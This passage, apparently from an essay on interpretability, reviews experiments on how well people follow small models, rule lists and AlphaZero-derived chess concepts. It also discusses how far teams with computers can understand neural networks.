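- Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), including Feldman, model a learner who considers many rules built from simple parts and treats the shorter ones as more probable at the start.
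- Others describe concepts with decision trees instead of formulas.

All of these measures favor short descriptions, but they use different description languages. Changing the language changes a description's length by at most a constant, but when descriptions are only one to ten symbols long, that constant can change the whole ranking. The experiments therefore support a general link between length and difficulty, but no particular measure of length. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, asks how far the result extends beyond Boolean concepts. The participants' task of discovering and remembering a rule also differs from that of an engineer who has the rule on a screen.

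### Following a model step by step

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment closer to the engineer's situation. The researchers showed 1,000 people three small models with two to five inputs: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that becomes a probability) and a neural network with a handful of units. For each model, participants first worked out the output for a given input, using worksheets for the arithmetic. They then said what the output would be if one input changed slightly, without repeating the whole calculation. All questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent on each task and 25 per cent on both. The table shows the results for the 930 people who said they had tried their best and passed a simple addition test.

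| Model | Output for a given input | Output after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the network, people's answers after a small change were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. Some people spent more than half an hour on it. People generally took longer when a model performed more operations. Slack and colleagues also write that accuracy falls as operations increase, but among models of the same type, this was clear only for decision trees. The networks performed more operations than the other models and were also a different type, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of operation count.

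People could not reliably follow the largest networks, which performed somewhat over 100 operations. NP-hardness does not explain any of these failures, because the number of steps needed to run a small network grows only in proportion to its number of connections. A phone can do the calculation in a tiny fraction of a second. Polynomial time is far too generous a definition of "feasible" for a person working alone. If understanding a network meant following its arithmetic by hand, no theorem would be needed to show that people cannot understand language models.

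Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how well people could use short lists of rules for recommending meals or medicines. The recommendations were for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who had passed the practice questions and did not take too long over an answer. The lists had up to ten lines, not counting separate definitions. Participants had to derive a recommendation, check one they were given, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the correctness of a recommendation.

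Each additional line added about one second to people's response times, while each additional intermediate concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six. No kind of added complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and had already excluded those who couldn't do the task. In nearly every comparison, people made more mistakes and took longer on questions about a change. Checking a recommendation usually took longer than deriving one, although complexity theorists expect checking to be the easier task for problems in NP. This doesn't contradict the theory, because applying ten rules is easy in either direction, and at this scale the wording of a question matters more than its complexity class.

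### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A person may be able to learn something useful from a network without following its arithmetic. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for directions of activity that distinguish the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept those that seemed absent from human games and that helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves.

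Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions with its calculations but no explanation in words, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. In one of the initial puzzles, one grandmaster immediately developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that would leave the opponent's king exposed many moves later. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's play, and two of four new ones afterwards.

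An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Three of them were given 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth was given 16, so these gains represent only five, three, two and one more correct answers. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. In at least one case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle but missed it in a later one for the same concept.

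The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided discovery and teaching "is possible at the highest human level". That is fair as a claim about possibility, since the study suggests that experts can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts from a few examples. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected ones that were teachable. The grandmasters also didn't learn how the network computes anything, which would be a different kind of understanding.

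### People with tools and colleagues

The participants in these experiments worked alone on small systems, usually for an hour or two at most. Some had a little help, such as a worksheet or a display that added up weights. Franco and colleagues limited the number of clicks to discourage trial and error. Experiments like these can show which features of a small system make it harder for one person to follow, but not how much a team of engineers with computers and several years could follow.

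Even pencil and paper greatly extend how far people can follow a computation. A standard method solves the knapsack problem by filling in a table. Murawski and Bossaerts estimate that for one of their instances this method would need about 109 bits of memory, which is many times what a person can hold in mind but takes up only a line or two on paper. They found no sign that people used the method.

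Good notation can also reduce the number of steps, as the formula n(n+1)/2 does for sums, but new notation takes time to learn. When Lage and colleagues gave intermediate concepts a name and a separate definition, people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the rules spelled out the same conditions. Each name appeared only twice in a list that people used once. An engineer who uses a name every day for years probably saves more time than it took to learn, but a short experiment can't detect that.

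Software removes the limit of about 100 operations almost entirely. With a computer, anyone can run the small networks that so many participants failed to follow, and can try all 32 settings of a five-variable formula almost instantly. Software helps much less against exponential growth. If eight billion people each had a computer that tested a billion inputs a second, and they divided the work perfectly for a year, they could test every input of a circuit with about 88 input bits. Doubling the number of people would add only one more bit. For a circuit with 300 input bits, they would test a negligible fraction of the inputs.

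A team with computers is still a bounded agent, so the theorems about halting, smallest sufficient reasons and obfuscated programs apply to it as they do to a single person, under the same assumptions. An untrusted helper with more computing power may convince the team of an answer, but only if the helper can find that answer.

A team with a searchable database can work past the limits on what one person can read or remember, so Rao's threshold k, the greatest complexity a human mind can handle, would be much higher for the team. The counting arguments still limit how short a description can be, but the team can use one that no member could read in a lifetime.

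To divide up the work of understanding a system, a team also needs the system to have parts that can be understood mostly separately. Chips have such parts, but in ARC's 432-weight network many units connect strongly to many others, so anyone responsible for one of these units would have to know about many of the rest. More people and faster computers don't help much with that network until somebody finds a better way to describe it.

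Even when the division of labour works, it may leave nobody who understands the whole. The 200-terabyte proof about colouring numbers is an extreme case. Mathematicians know that the claim is true and how the program searched, but they can explain why 7,825 is the first number that fails only by pointing to the search.
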